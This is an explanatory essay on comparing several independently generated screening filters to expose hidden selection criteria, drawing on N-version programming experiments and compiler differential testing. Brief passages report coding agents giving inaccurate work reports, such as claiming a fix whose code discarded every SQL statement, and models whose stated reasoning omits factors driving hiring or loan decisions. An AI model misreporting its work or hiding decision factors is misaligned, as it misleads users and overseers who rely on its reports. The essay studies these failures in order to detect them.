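# Comparing independently generated screening filters to find hidden selection criteria

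## Several filters from one instruction: the idea and a small example

A screening filter is a program that reads a record (a job application, a patient file, a loan request) and outputs accept or reject. A language-model agent can now write one on request. These agents produce text and code from instructions in ordinary language and can run the code they produce. The *screening specification* is the instruction given to the agent about which records the filter should accept.

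A filter produced this way may apply a *hidden criterion*, a condition that changes its decisions although the specification neither states nor implies it. One way to look for hidden criteria is to have several filters, called *versions*, written separately from the same specification, using different models, random seeds or prompt wordings. The whole set of versions is the *pool*. The person checking runs every version on the same records and looks at each *disagreement record*, which is a record that at least one version accepts and at least one rejects.

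The idea comes from software engineering. *Differential testing*, a standard way of finding faults in compilers, runs several implementations on the same inputs and examines every difference in output, without an answer key. An older, related technique, *N-version programming*, runs several separately written versions of a program together and combines their outputs by vote.

### From an instruction to a program

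Real screening instructions are loose. Education Week (2026) printed a school-district official's prompt for an AI hiring agent. The prompt tells the model to act as an expert in school human resources and gives it the goal of speeding up the first screening of résumés in batches. The accompanying template leaves a space for what the district is looking for. The official asked for a comparison of résumés, not a program, but an agent given a large table has good reason to write a program anyway.

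Agents filter data in code because a model has to process every row that enters its working text, and long inputs are slow and expensive. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recommended in a November 2025 post that agents filter large datasets in code and pass only the results to the model. In the post's example, the agent reads five rows of a 10,000-row spreadsheet. This is an improvement for most office work, and it also keeps private data away from the model. In screening, however, the rejected rows may never reach the model, so an agent that gets back only a count and a few accepted applicants has no chance to notice a bad rejection. The same post describes agents saving working code as reusable functions, so a faulty filter can also be applied to next month's applicants.

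Writing the filter requires choices that the instruction leaves open. "Three years of relevant experience" has to become a comparison on some column of the table, which depends on which column is used, which jobs count as relevant, and what happens when the cell is empty. The program will do something definite in every case, even if nobody thought about it.

### Five filters and a thousand applicants

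In this invented example, an employer tells an agent to shortlist data analysts with at least three years of relevant experience, SQL (the usual language for querying databases) and a degree or equivalent. There are 1,000 applicants and five versions of the filter, A to E.

A, B and E accept the same 400 people. C also rejects 40 of them because they have a career gap of more than 12 months. D also rejects 25 of the 400 because it does not count a bootcamp (a short, intensive training course) as "equivalent" to a degree. Five people are in both groups, so there are 40 + 25 − 5 = 60 disagreement records.

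Another 30 applicants left the "years of experience" field blank, but their job histories in the same file show enough years. They also meet the other conditions under any interpretation, yet all five filters reject them.

| Applicants | Number | Versions that accept | Versions that reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, no complication | 340 | A, B, C, D, E | none |
| Career gap only | 35 | A, B, D, E | C |
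| Bootcamp only | 20 | A, B, C, E | D |
| Career gap and bootcamp | 5 | A, B, E | C, D |
| Qualified, blank field | 30 | none | A, B, C, D, E |
| Not qualified | 570 | none | A, B, C, D, E |

The comparison has to go record by record, because totals hide most of this. C's shortlist has 360 names and D's has 375, a difference of 15, yet the two filters disagree about 55 people. Something similar happens with real résumés. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, compared a single model call per application with a procedure in which an employer's agent and a candidate's agent first exchange evidence. With the model Opus 4.7 the two procedures advanced 34.0% and 35.5% of applications, which looks like near-agreement. But the two-agent procedure also rejected applications that the single call had advanced, and at similar volumes different applications got through. (In that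 study the models judged the résumés directly and wrote no filter code.)

### Why not just read the code?

The core of filter C might look like this:

```
def accept(r):
    if (r["years_experience"] or 0) < 3:   return False
    if "SQL" not in r["skills"]:           return False
    if r["longest_gap_months"] > 12:       return False
    return r["education"] in DEGREE_OR_EQUIVALENT
```

Anyone can see the gap rule, but a reviewer might not object to it, and one with recruiting experience may well overlook it, because it resembles ordinary recruiting practice. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School told the Harvard Gazette (2021) that half of US companies filter out applicants who have been out of work for the last six months or have a gap of more than six months in their history. He had just published *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a study of the people such filters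 exclude.

The other two problems are harder to spot because neither is spelled out in the code. D's treatment of bootcamps comes from a missing entry in a list elsewhere in the program. The 30 blank fields are a problem because `or 0` turns an empty cell into zero, which is less than three. A reviewer checking the code against the instruction would mark that line correct. To find the fault, the reviewer has to imagine a kind of record that is not on the screen.

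Research has so far done little to help this reviewer. *A Framework for Identifying, Categorizing, and Explaining Bias in AI-Generated Code* (2026) points out that earlier work measured how common bias is in generated code, or tried to prevent it, and mostly overlooked the developers who must decide whether to accept the code.

The agent's summary is a less reliable guide than the code. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) starts from cases in which a user challenged a claim in an agent's report and the agent admitted the claim was inaccurate or unsupported. In one case, an agent reported that it had fixed a database's initialization, but the routine it had written discarded every SQL statement. Because users caught all of these cases, they can't be used to estimate how often such reports are wrong.

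A summary can also be accurate but leave out what mattered. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models, mostly from 2025, make hiring, loan and admission decisions directly. They varied one attribute of an application at a time and looked for shifts in the decisions that the models' written reasoning did not explain. When they varied the religious affiliation stated in loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. A filter is easier to inspect than a model that judges each case afresh, because the filter's conditions must be in the code, but an agent's written description of the filter may leave some of them out.

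### No answer key for a shortlist

Testing a program normally means comparing its output with the right answer, and a trusted source of right answers is called an *oracle*. In their 2015 survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe an ideal oracle that is always right, but say it is unattainable except in trivial cases. Some failures, such as crashes, are obvious without an oracle, but a wrongful rejection only makes the list slightly shorter.

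Screening filters are what the survey, following the computer scientist Weyuker, calls non-testable programs, those "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". An employer who already knew which applicants belonged on the shortlist would not need a filter. Barr and colleagues treat human judgment as the last resort when every other oracle fails, but reading all 1,000 files is the work the filter was meant to save.

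Reading every file would not settle everything either. Two careful recruiters could disagree about bootcamps because "or equivalent" is an *ambiguity*, a part of the specification with more than one reasonable reading. The 25 bootcamp graduates can't be classified correctly until the employer decides whether a bootcamp counts as equivalent. The closest practical substitute for an oracle is a *reference filter*, which a person writes and checks so that it applies only what the specification states. That person still has to resolve the ambiguities, and can fail to handle blank fields as easily as a model can.

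Separately written versions can substitute for a test oracle. The survey calls an independently produced second program a pseudo-oracle and generalizes the idea to *k* versions, where a result passes if at least *t* of the outputs agree. A screening filter has only two outputs, so at least three of five filters always agree, and a majority threshold would never flag a record. Only requiring unanimity (*t* = 5) flags the 60 disagreement records. It still passes the 30 blank-field rejections, because all five filters agree on them.

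*Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) uses the rate at which generated programs disagree to derive a lower bound on their error rate. Let $E$ be the probability that a generated program gives the wrong output on a typical input, and $I$ the probability that two generated programs give different outputs on it. Two programs can differ only if at least one of them is wrong, which has probability at most $E + E$. So $I \le 2E$, which means the error rate is at least half the disagreement rate.

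In the example, two different filters picked at random disagree on an average of 25 applicants in 1,000, so $I$ is 2.5% and the average error must be at least 1.25%. If bootcamps do count as equivalent, the actual average error is 4.3%. Nearly all of the gap between 1.25% and 4.3% comes from the 30 blank-field applicants, who add three percentage points to every filter's error but nothing to the disagreement.

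The theorem also assumes that each task has one correct program. That is reasonable for the programming exercises in Valentin and colleagues' experiments, but an instruction containing "or equivalent" does not specify a single correct program. If the employer decides that bootcamps do not count, the average error of the same five filters becomes 5.6%, although their code is unchanged and $I$ is still 2.5%.

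### Three causes of a disagreement

A disagreement record is therefore a reason to look, but the reviewer may not find a fault. The same happens when testing other kinds of software. *CornerCase* (2026), a system that compares implementations of the same protocol, finds differences caused by user misconfiguration, differences where the specification arguably permits both behaviours, and genuine bugs. It uses a language model to comment on each difference and score from 0 to 10 how likely it is to be a real problem, so that people can review the most likely problems first.

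It is useful to sort disagreements between screening filters by whether they come from coding errors, different readings of an ambiguity, or hidden criteria. A reviewer can tell these apart by taking the condition that produced the disagreement and looking for the words in the specification that it implements.

None of the 60 disagreement records comes from a coding error, but such an error could also produce disagreements. If filter B had tested for more than three years instead of at least three, everyone with exactly three years would have become a disagreement record. B's code would contradict the words "at least" in the instruction, so fixing the code would resolve these disagreements.

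D's rejections also trace back to the wording "or equivalent", but that phrase doesn't settle whether a bootcamp counts. Debugging can't settle it either, so the employer has to decide, and the answer should go into the specification. The ambiguity is no less serious than a coding error, because the outcome for 25 people depended on a question the employer may not have known was open.

Nothing in the instruction's wording supports C's gap rule, so it is a hidden criterion. Reading "relevant experience" as recent experience wouldn't justify the rule, because C checks the longest gap, which may be fifteen years back, rather than when the last job ended. The employer should either remove the rule from the filter or adopt it openly and take responsibility for it.

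The cause of a disagreement can't be determined from the votes alone. Four filters outvote C on the 35 applicants with only a gap, and four outvote D on the 20 with only a bootcamp, but only C is applying a criterion that nobody asked for. Five more applicants have both a gap and a bootcamp. If the employer rules bootcamps out, C was right to reject these five, but for a reason unrelated to their qualifications. A reviewer who checks only whether each decision was correct would count them in C's favour.

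### What a majority vote does with the thirty

A vote among the filters is a poor substitute for the review. In the example, the vote produces the same 400 names as A, B and E. This removes the gap rule, which is good, but it also means that bootcamps count, though nobody has asked the employer about them. The 30 applicants with blank fields are still rejected, because all five filters reject them.

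Automatic selection methods make the same assumption. In *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) generate many candidate programs from one prompt, run them on automatically generated inputs, group them by behaviour and return the most central program of the larger group. They hypothesise that the larger group is more likely to contain correct programs. This makes good sense when the mistakes differ from one program to the next. Given the five filters here, their method would return A, B or E, and the 30 would stay rejected.

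A *coincident failure* occurs when two or more versions are wrong on the same input. A *shared criterion* is a hidden criterion that causes such failures and that every version in the pool applies, so it produces no disagreement. Here it amounts to "the experience field must be filled in". The effect on applicants is the same whether or not a model intended that rule. A bigger pool does not help by itself, because fifty filters that all treat a blank as zero would reject the same people.

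A sixth filter, F, would help if it worked out years of experience from the job history when the field is blank. All 30 applicants would then become disagreement records, and a reviewer reading those records would find the problem within minutes. A majority vote would still reject all 30, five to one, and F would look faulty even though it is the only filter that treats them correctly.

### Where the evidence comes from

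Whether a pool of real filters would contain an F is an empirical question, but no published study appears to have run this exact procedure on screening filters. Non-exhaustive searches of preprints since mid-2025 found none, so the evidence comes from related experiments.

Valentin et al. and He et al. compare separately generated programs, but on general programming tasks, where the specification is supposed to determine the correct answer. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2023) examines generated decision code, including an employability function by GPT-4 that favoured candidates aged 30 to 50. It tests each function separately by changing one attribute at a time, which finds a criterion only if the tester has thought to vary that attribute.

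*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) is similar in another respect, since it had several models repeatedly screen the same research papers for literature reviews against the same two inclusion criteria. But instead of writing filters, the models scored each paper themselves from 1 to 7 on each criterion, and a paper was included if it scored at least 5 on both. A model that scores papers directly can make allowances for an incomplete record, whereas a filter handles every blank field by the rule in its code.

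## Independent versions of one program, 1977–1990

Since the 1970s, software engineers have studied whether people who write the same program separately make the same mistakes. In 1977 L. Chen and Algirdas Avizienis, of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), proposed N-version programming to protect against design faults, the mistakes programmers leave in code. Although a spare part can replace one that wears out, a copy of a program has all the faults of the original, so Chen and Avizienis wanted separately written versions to decide the output by majority vote.

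### The gain that independence promises

Suppose each version fails on a randomly chosen input with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two versions then both fail with probability $p^2$. A majority vote among three goes wrong only if at least two fail, which has probability $3p^2(1-p)+p^3$. With $p = 0.001$, that is about 3 inputs in a million, compared with 1,000 in a million for a single version. A vote among five would go wrong on about one input in 100 million.

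By the mid-1980s a few safety-critical systems were running two programs side by side. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Swedish State Railways used two programs for signalling around Gothenburg, and any difference between them turned the lights red. Both systems treated a difference as a reason to stop instead of taking a vote. Comparing screening filters is closer to this approach than to voting.

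Some engineers also wanted to use a second version as a pseudo-oracle in testing, assuming that the output was right wherever the two agreed. Knight and Leveson point out that two earlier experiments did this without checking the outputs that agreed. An error common to both versions would have gone unnoticed.

### Twenty-seven versions and a million inputs

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested the independence assumption directly. They gave 27 students, nine in Virginia and eighteen in Irvine, the specification of a simple anti-missile program, which reads simulated radar echoes, evaluates fifteen conditions (for example, whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. A research institute had used an earlier version of the specification in a smaller experiment,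 so Knight and Leveson could remove the ambiguities it had revealed.

The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each received fifteen sample inputs with the correct outputs. A finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Each program got a different set of cases, because a common test would have tended to remove the same faults from all of them.

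Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a "gold" program, which had already gone through several million test cases. They counted a failure whenever a version crashed or any of its 241 output values differed from the gold program's.

Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight versions failed together on two of those.

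Some coincidences would occur by chance. To find out how many, let $p_i$ be the failure probability of version $i$. If the versions fail independently, the probabilities that none, exactly one, or more than one of them fails on a given input are

$$P_0=\prod_i (1-p_i),\qquad P_1=\sum_i \frac{P_0\,p_i}{1-p_i},\qquad P_{\text{more}}=1-P_0-P_1 .$$

With $n$ inputs and $K$ observed coincident failures, the test statistic is

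$$z=\frac{K-nP_{\text{more}}}{\sqrt{nP_{\text{more}}(1-P_{\text{more}})}} .$$

The test statistic measures how many standard deviations the observed number of joint failures lies above the number expected if the versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson needed a value above 2.33 to reject independence at the 99% level, and they got 100.51. Their paper does not give the expected number, but its 27 failure rates imply about 127, so the versions failed together roughly ten times as often as independent versions would have.

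The excess was far larger for some pairs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. Multiplying their failure rates gives an expected overlap of less than one input.

Comparing all 27 versions would have shown a difference on every recorded failure, because at most eight versions failed on any one input and at least nineteen gave the gold program's answer. The paper's counts add up to about 16,500 inputs on which at least one version failed, and on about 15,200 of them only one did. Comparison would miss a fault shared by all 27 versions and the gold program. Knight and Leveson thought such a fault very unlikely and noted that it could only strengthen their conclusion about dependence, but it would matter to anyone using comparison to find errors.

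### What the shared faults looked like

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved two or more programs. One shared fault arose in deciding whether three points lie on a straight line. Some students calculated the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if that angle is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student tested for only one of those values. This omission caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed whenever the second did.

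Every author in the five-filter example made this same sort of mistake by forgetting records with a blank experience field. Knight and Leveson did not attribute any of the shared faults they found to the specification, so a clearer instruction would not prevent all such faults.

*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) later traced the failures to the code. Brilliant and colleagues found correlated failures caused by apparently different logical errors, and concluded that some special cases in the input are hard to handle in several parts of the solution. They also thought that minor changes to the development environment would do little to reduce such failures. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, which examined 20 programs from another experiment, likewise found that both related and unrelated errors can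 cause coincident failures.

Two screening filters might reject the same applicant because of different faults. Given an applicant with two overlapping jobs, one filter might subtract the overlap twice, and the other might keep only the most recent job. A reviewer comparing the two programs line by line would find no common fault.

### The dispute

Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph strongly disputed the result. The "fundamental conjecture" of N-version programming, as Avizienis had called it, was that separate programming efforts would make similar errors unlikely. He and Lyu argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered the objections one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

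The critics cited a UCLA flight-control experiment with six versions. Its programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. They added that the UCLA team had published no failure rates that could be used to test independence. The reply is convincing on this point, especially given what the fault analysis had found.

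The critics also considered 200 acceptance test cases far too few. Knight and Leveson said that the students had tested their programs before submitting them, and that the average failure rate of 0.0007 was lower than in the UCLA experiments for which a rate was reported. They conceded that one of those experiments may have used deliberately difficult inputs. More testing would have removed some faults, but perhaps not the shared ones. In a study of eight versions, Shimeall and Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind correlated failures. A likely reason is that people who overlook a case when programming also overlook it when writing tests.

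The launch task was also smaller. Its specification ran to 6 pages and its shortest program to 327 lines, while UCLA's specification ran to 64 pages and its programs to at least 1,250 lines. Knight and Leveson considered both projects small by industrial standards. They added that the UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures, which left the programmers less room to differ. Writing a screening instruction involves the same trade-off, because specifying how to calculate experience removes an ambiguity but also makes the versions more alike.

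Objecting to the use of students is fair, but the same objection applies to the UCLA experiments. One Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional experience, and that person's program still failed together with the program of a Virginia student who had none.

Avizienis even objected to the word "experiment", because it implies that others can repeat the procedure, but Knight and Leveson had published their specification. A NASA-led group that included Kelly had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently, using a different set of 20 programs. Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's study in 2026 with programs written by language models.

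N-version programming can still be useful, and Knight and Leveson never claimed otherwise. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini note in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that voting groups of three of the 27 programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups were considerably worse than some single programs.

### Errors that other conditions hide

Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, gave another reason for caution about the size of the effect. He had worked on a project in which separate teams wrote programs for a nuclear reactor protection system, and some pairs of faults caused coincident failures although they had nothing visible in common. This happened because of how the programs combined conditions. When several conditions are joined with OR, a mistake in one does not affect the output if any of the others is true, so two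 separate mistakes can only show up on the same limited set of inputs. The launch program contains many such OR combinations, so Bishop suspected that it was close to a worst case.

Screening filters usually join their conditions with AND, which has a similar effect because a filter can wrongly reject only someone who meets all the conditions. Suppose one applicant in 50 meets them all, and two filters each wrongly reject a random 10% of those people. Each filter then wrongly rejects 0.2% of all applicants. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.0004% as the share of applicants wrongly rejected by both filters, but the true share is 0.02%, or 50 times as much.

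This kind of dependence does little harm to a comparison. Among the qualified applicants, the two filters still err independently, so 90% of either filter's wrongful rejections show up as disagreements. A statistic like Knight and Leveson's can therefore be very large even when a comparison would find most of the errors. The comparison's success depends on how likely the second filter is to be wrong on the records that the first gets wrong.

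### Why separate authors fail together

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee of NASA had already worked out a general explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They considered all the programmers who might write the program and defined $\theta(x)$ as the proportion whose version would fail on input $x$. This is also the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on that input.

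Take two versions written with no contact between their authors. On a fixed input $x$, each fails with probability $\theta(x)$ and neither affects the other, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives $E[\theta^2]$. Since the variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

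Multiplying the two average failure rates gives only the first term. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if $\theta$ is the same for practically every input. Eckhardt and Lee thought a constant $\theta$ unlikely in most applications, and it is hard to imagine in screening, where many records are straightforward and a few have blank fields or describe unusual careers.

Their illustration uses two coins. Each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails under one condition and a 0.6 chance under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails with probability $0.5(0.4)^2 + 0.5(0.6)^2 = 0.26$, slightly more than the 0.25 expected from independent coins, because the coins are always under the same condition, even though they don't influence each other.

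The difference can be much larger. In another of their illustrations, a version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average, and no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail. If versions failed independently, a vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but when $\theta$ varies, seventeen are needed.

The equation describes an average over all the pairs of programs that could be written, so a particular set of programs may do better or worse. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) tested 34 versions of an aircraft navigation program on 100,000 inputs. Only four versions failed at all, and there were 57 coincident failures, which Cai, Lyu and Vouk considered evidence in favour of the method. The published failure rates imply about 63 coincident failures under independence, so the total is close to what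 independence predicts. But one pair failed together 25 times when about 8 would be expected, and another pair never did when about 17 would be expected.

### What two filters reveal about each other

For a filter, $\theta(x)$ is the chance that a version written from the instruction makes the wrong decision on record $x$. Suppose $\theta(x)$ is 0.5 on 1% of records and zero on the rest. On average, each version is then wrong on 0.5% of records, and two versions are both wrong on $0.01 \times 0.5^2 = 0.25\%$ of them. This is a hundred times the 0.0025% we would expect if their errors were independent.

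Two filters that can only accept or reject disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. That happens with probability

$$P(\text{disagree}) = 2E[\theta(1-\theta)],$$

which here is $2 \times 0.01 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.005$. The next table keeps the difficult 1% and varies the chance of error on it. The figures are expected numbers per 100,000 records.

| $\theta$ on the difficult 1% | Errors by each version | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | Disagreements |
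|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 180 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 250 | 2.5 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 810 | 8.1 | 180 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |

With $\theta = 1$, every version makes the wrong decision on all 1,000 difficult records, so the comparison shows no disagreements. This is how the model represents a shared criterion. The 0.1 and 0.9 rows are almost as troubling, because they have the same disagreement count even though the filters make nine times as many errors at 0.9. A reviewer who sees 180 disagreements can't tell from the number alone whether the odd one out is usually wrong or usually right.

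More versions help if $\theta$ is high but below 1. A pool of $k$ versions disagrees on a given record with probability $1-\theta^k-(1-\theta)^k$. With $\theta = 0.9$, two versions flag 18% of the difficult records, five flag 41% and twenty flag 88%. With $\theta = 1$, the versions never disagree, so adding more doesn't help.

Voting makes errors more likely on the same records. With $\theta = 0.9$, a single version is wrong 90% of the time, but a majority of five is wrong 99% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee showed that adding versions can make a voting system less reliable if there are enough inputs that more than half of all programmers get wrong. Cai and colleagues report such a case from an earlier NASA experiment with the same navigation program, in which 11 of the 20 teams forgot to reduce the sensor readings to 12 bits. Before testing exposed the fault, those 11 programs could have outvoted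 the nine without it. Four of the 34 Hong Kong teams made the same mistake seventeen years later, in a different programming language.

Some experimental evidence supports examining every difference. In a later study of the reactor programs, the researchers looked at all three versions whenever any two differed, and found 31 of 33 distinct faults. Two other experiments, which counted a fault as found only when a majority vote identified the wrong version, found 18 of 27 and 123 of 270. Bishop thinks the stricter rule may account for part of the gap. The programs also differed, so the three figures don't isolate the effect of the rule.

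### Only two possible answers

The last row of the table would be different if the programs could give more than one wrong answer. Suppose a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of $w$ values. Two wrong versions then give different answers with probability $1 - 1/w$. With nine possible wrong answers, two versions that are always wrong disagree eight times out of nine. A filter has only one possible wrong answer for each record, so $w = 1$ and two wrong versions must agree.

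Real mistakes don't spread evenly over the possible answers, and two programmers who make the same slip will probably get the same wrong number. A wide range of outputs still helps, which is one advantage compiler testing has over screening. The launch programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment had some of this advantage, because each returned 241 yes-or-no values, only one of which was the launch decision, and could also crash. Two versions could therefore be wrong on the same input in different ways.

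Bishop recommends exposing intermediate calculations when comparing programs. A filter could likewise output the years of experience it calculated and the result of each condition, along with its decision. If two filters wrongly rejected the same applicant for different reasons, their outputs would then differ. The comparison would still miss the blank-field applicants, because all five filters calculate zero years for them.

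### Using two development methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that every version comes from the same population of programmers working in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that come from different development methods. Methods A and B might use different programming languages or testing procedures. Each has its own function, $\theta_A$ or $\theta_B$, because an input that is difficult under one method may be easy under the other. The probability that a version from A and a version from B both fail is

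$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If B tends to succeed on the inputs where A fails, the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose A is wrong half the time on 1% of records and B is wrong half the time on a different 1%, with no errors elsewhere. The covariance is then −0.000025, which cancels the product of the average failure rates, so the two are never wrong together. They disagree on 1% of all records, twice as many as two versions from the same method would.

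Adding a version from a different method helps most where one method always fails. With $\theta_A = 1$ on the blank-field records, another version from A adds nothing, but one version from a method with $\theta_B = 0$ on those records produces a disagreement on every one. Filter F in the five-filter example does this by calculating experience from the job history.

Such a method is hard to find. In the reactor project, one program's fault could only turn a 0 into a 1 and another's could only turn a 1 into a 0, so the two could never be wrong together. The equivalent for filters is a pair in which one is too strict and the other too lenient on the same condition. But nobody planned the reactor pair, and using different programming languages does not guarantee different faults. In the experiments that Bishop reviewed, the choice of language had little connection with the number of common faults.

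Littlewood and colleagues add that $\theta$ can't usually be measured for a new program, because estimating it for even one input would take many separately written versions. A language model makes this much easier because it can write fifty filters in an afternoon. Running those filters on a record shows how often that model, with that prompt, decides each way, but not which decision is right or what $\theta$ would be for a different model.

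### Correct versions that disagree

Correct versions can also disagree. Calculations have limited precision, and several results may be acceptable. If one result falls just above a threshold and another just below it, correct programs make different decisions. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson called this the consistent comparison problem in a 1989 paper.

Two filters can both reasonably implement "at least three years" and still disagree about an applicant who worked as a data analyst from 1 July 2020 to 1 July 2023. One filter counts calendar months, finds 36 and accepts the applicant. The other divides 1,095 days by 365.25, gets 2.998 years and rejects the applicant. With a large applicant pool and a round-number threshold, a reviewer could spend a lot of time on such borderline records.

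Earlier researchers who used the launch specification had found that tiny numerical differences made correct programs look faulty. Knight and Leveson therefore gave all the students a function for comparing numbers to a limited precision. The function didn't prevent every such difficulty. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Knight and Leveson counted the resulting differences as failures because the specification required comparing the angles.

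In many control systems the problem is harmless. Bishop points out that new radar data arrive continuously, so a borderline difference would delay a launch by only a few cycles. In reactor protection, either shutting down or waiting would be acceptable close to the limit. But a job applicant normally gets a single decision, and whether a borderline applicant passes may depend on how a programmer divided by the length of a year.

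Engineers can have the versions agree on intermediate results before making a decision, but Bishop warns that this restricts their designs and may make them less diverse. Filters could similarly share one function for calculating experience from dates. This would remove the disagreement over the three-year applicant, but any fault in the function would affect every filter. If the function returned zero for a job with no end date, all the filters would ignore applicants' experience in their current jobs, and comparing the filters would not reveal the error.

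## Comparing compilers, 1998–2013

A compiler translates a program from a language that people write, such as C, into instructions a processor can run. Companies and volunteer projects have written dozens of C compilers to the same published language standard. An engineer who wants separately written versions can collect existing ones, which avoids the main cost of N-version programming. No aircraft or reactor needs the output in real time, so when two compilers give different results, the tester doesn't have to choose between them immediately and can take as long as necessary to find out why they differ.

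### Differential testing at DIGITAL

McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, introduced the term "differential testing" for a method he had used on C compilers at the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation. His software generated random C programs and gave each one to the compiler under test and to several others. If the results differed, or if the compiler under test crashed or never finished, this indicated a possible bug. With this method, nobody has to do the tedious work of determining a random program's correct output by hand unless the compilers differ. McKeeman compared it to particle physics, where researchers go through millions of dull events to find a few interesting ones.

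Random characters make poor test programs because a compiler rejects them before most of its code has run. McKeeman defined seven levels of input, from random characters through grammatically correct C to programs modelled on real ones. Even the lowest levels exposed faults. One compiler crashed on an overlong line, and another could not handle a number with too many leading zeros.

Developers did not always welcome the results, and typically replied, "Nobody would do that." McKeeman concluded that the method suits software with few known faults. He also found that a single fault keeps producing differences until someone fixes it. Similarly, Filter C's gap rule in the five-filter example accounts for 40 disagreement records, but a reviewer only has to find it once.

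McKeeman did see a use for voting. He suggested running a million tests on competing compilers and counting how often each was outvoted. The developers of an outvoted compiler could then fix it or prove the majority wrong, which they would have no chance to do if the vote decided the output automatically.

### Csmith, step by step

The best-known tool of this kind is Csmith, which Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr built at the University of Utah. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, describe a procedure with six steps:

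1. Csmith builds a random program from a grammar covering a large part of C. At each point it picks a construct from a table of probabilities, checks that C allows the construct there, and selects or creates the variables it needs.
2. Before keeping a new piece of code, Csmith checks that the code is safe, meaning that its result doesn't depend on certain points that the C standard leaves open. If the check fails, Csmith drops the piece and tries again.
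3. The finished program prints a single number when it runs. This is a checksum, calculated from the final values of the program's global variables, so an error in almost any of them changes it.
4. A script compiles the program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the checksums. About 10% of the programs apparently never stop, and a time limit takes care of those.
5. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong. With three or more compilers, a vote suggests which.
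6. The tester cuts the program down to a few lines that still show the difference, because compiler developers ignore reports based on a huge random program.

Yang and colleagues found the most distinct crashes with large programs averaging 81 kilobytes, probably because a long program combines more language features in unusual ways.

Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to eleven compiler teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Of the reports, 79 were for GCC and 202 for LLVM, both widely used open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Even CompCert, much of which has a machine-checked proof of correctness, produced wrong output because of faults in the unproved parts. After its developers fixed these faults and extended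 the proof, testing that used six years of processor time found no more wrong code.

Some of the remaining faults in other compilers were extremely rare. When Yang and colleagues ran a million random programs through successive versions of LLVM, the newest version produced wrong code at a rate of about 0.0002%. A filter fault that rare would almost certainly not show up among 1,000 applicants. Unlike compiler testers, who can always generate more programs, an employer is limited to the real applicants it has.

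### What the standard leaves open

Two correct compilers can produce different results from the same program. In *CSMITHEDGE*, Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson give the example of a C function that squares a 32-bit integer and prints "Overflow!" if the result is negative. With an input of 1,000,000, the square is too large for 32 bits and wraps around to a negative number. GCC and LLVM print the message when optimization is off and print nothing at higher optimization levels. Both results are correct because the C standard imposes no requirements on a program whose signed arithmetic overflows. An optimizing compiler may therefore treat the square as never negative and delete the test.

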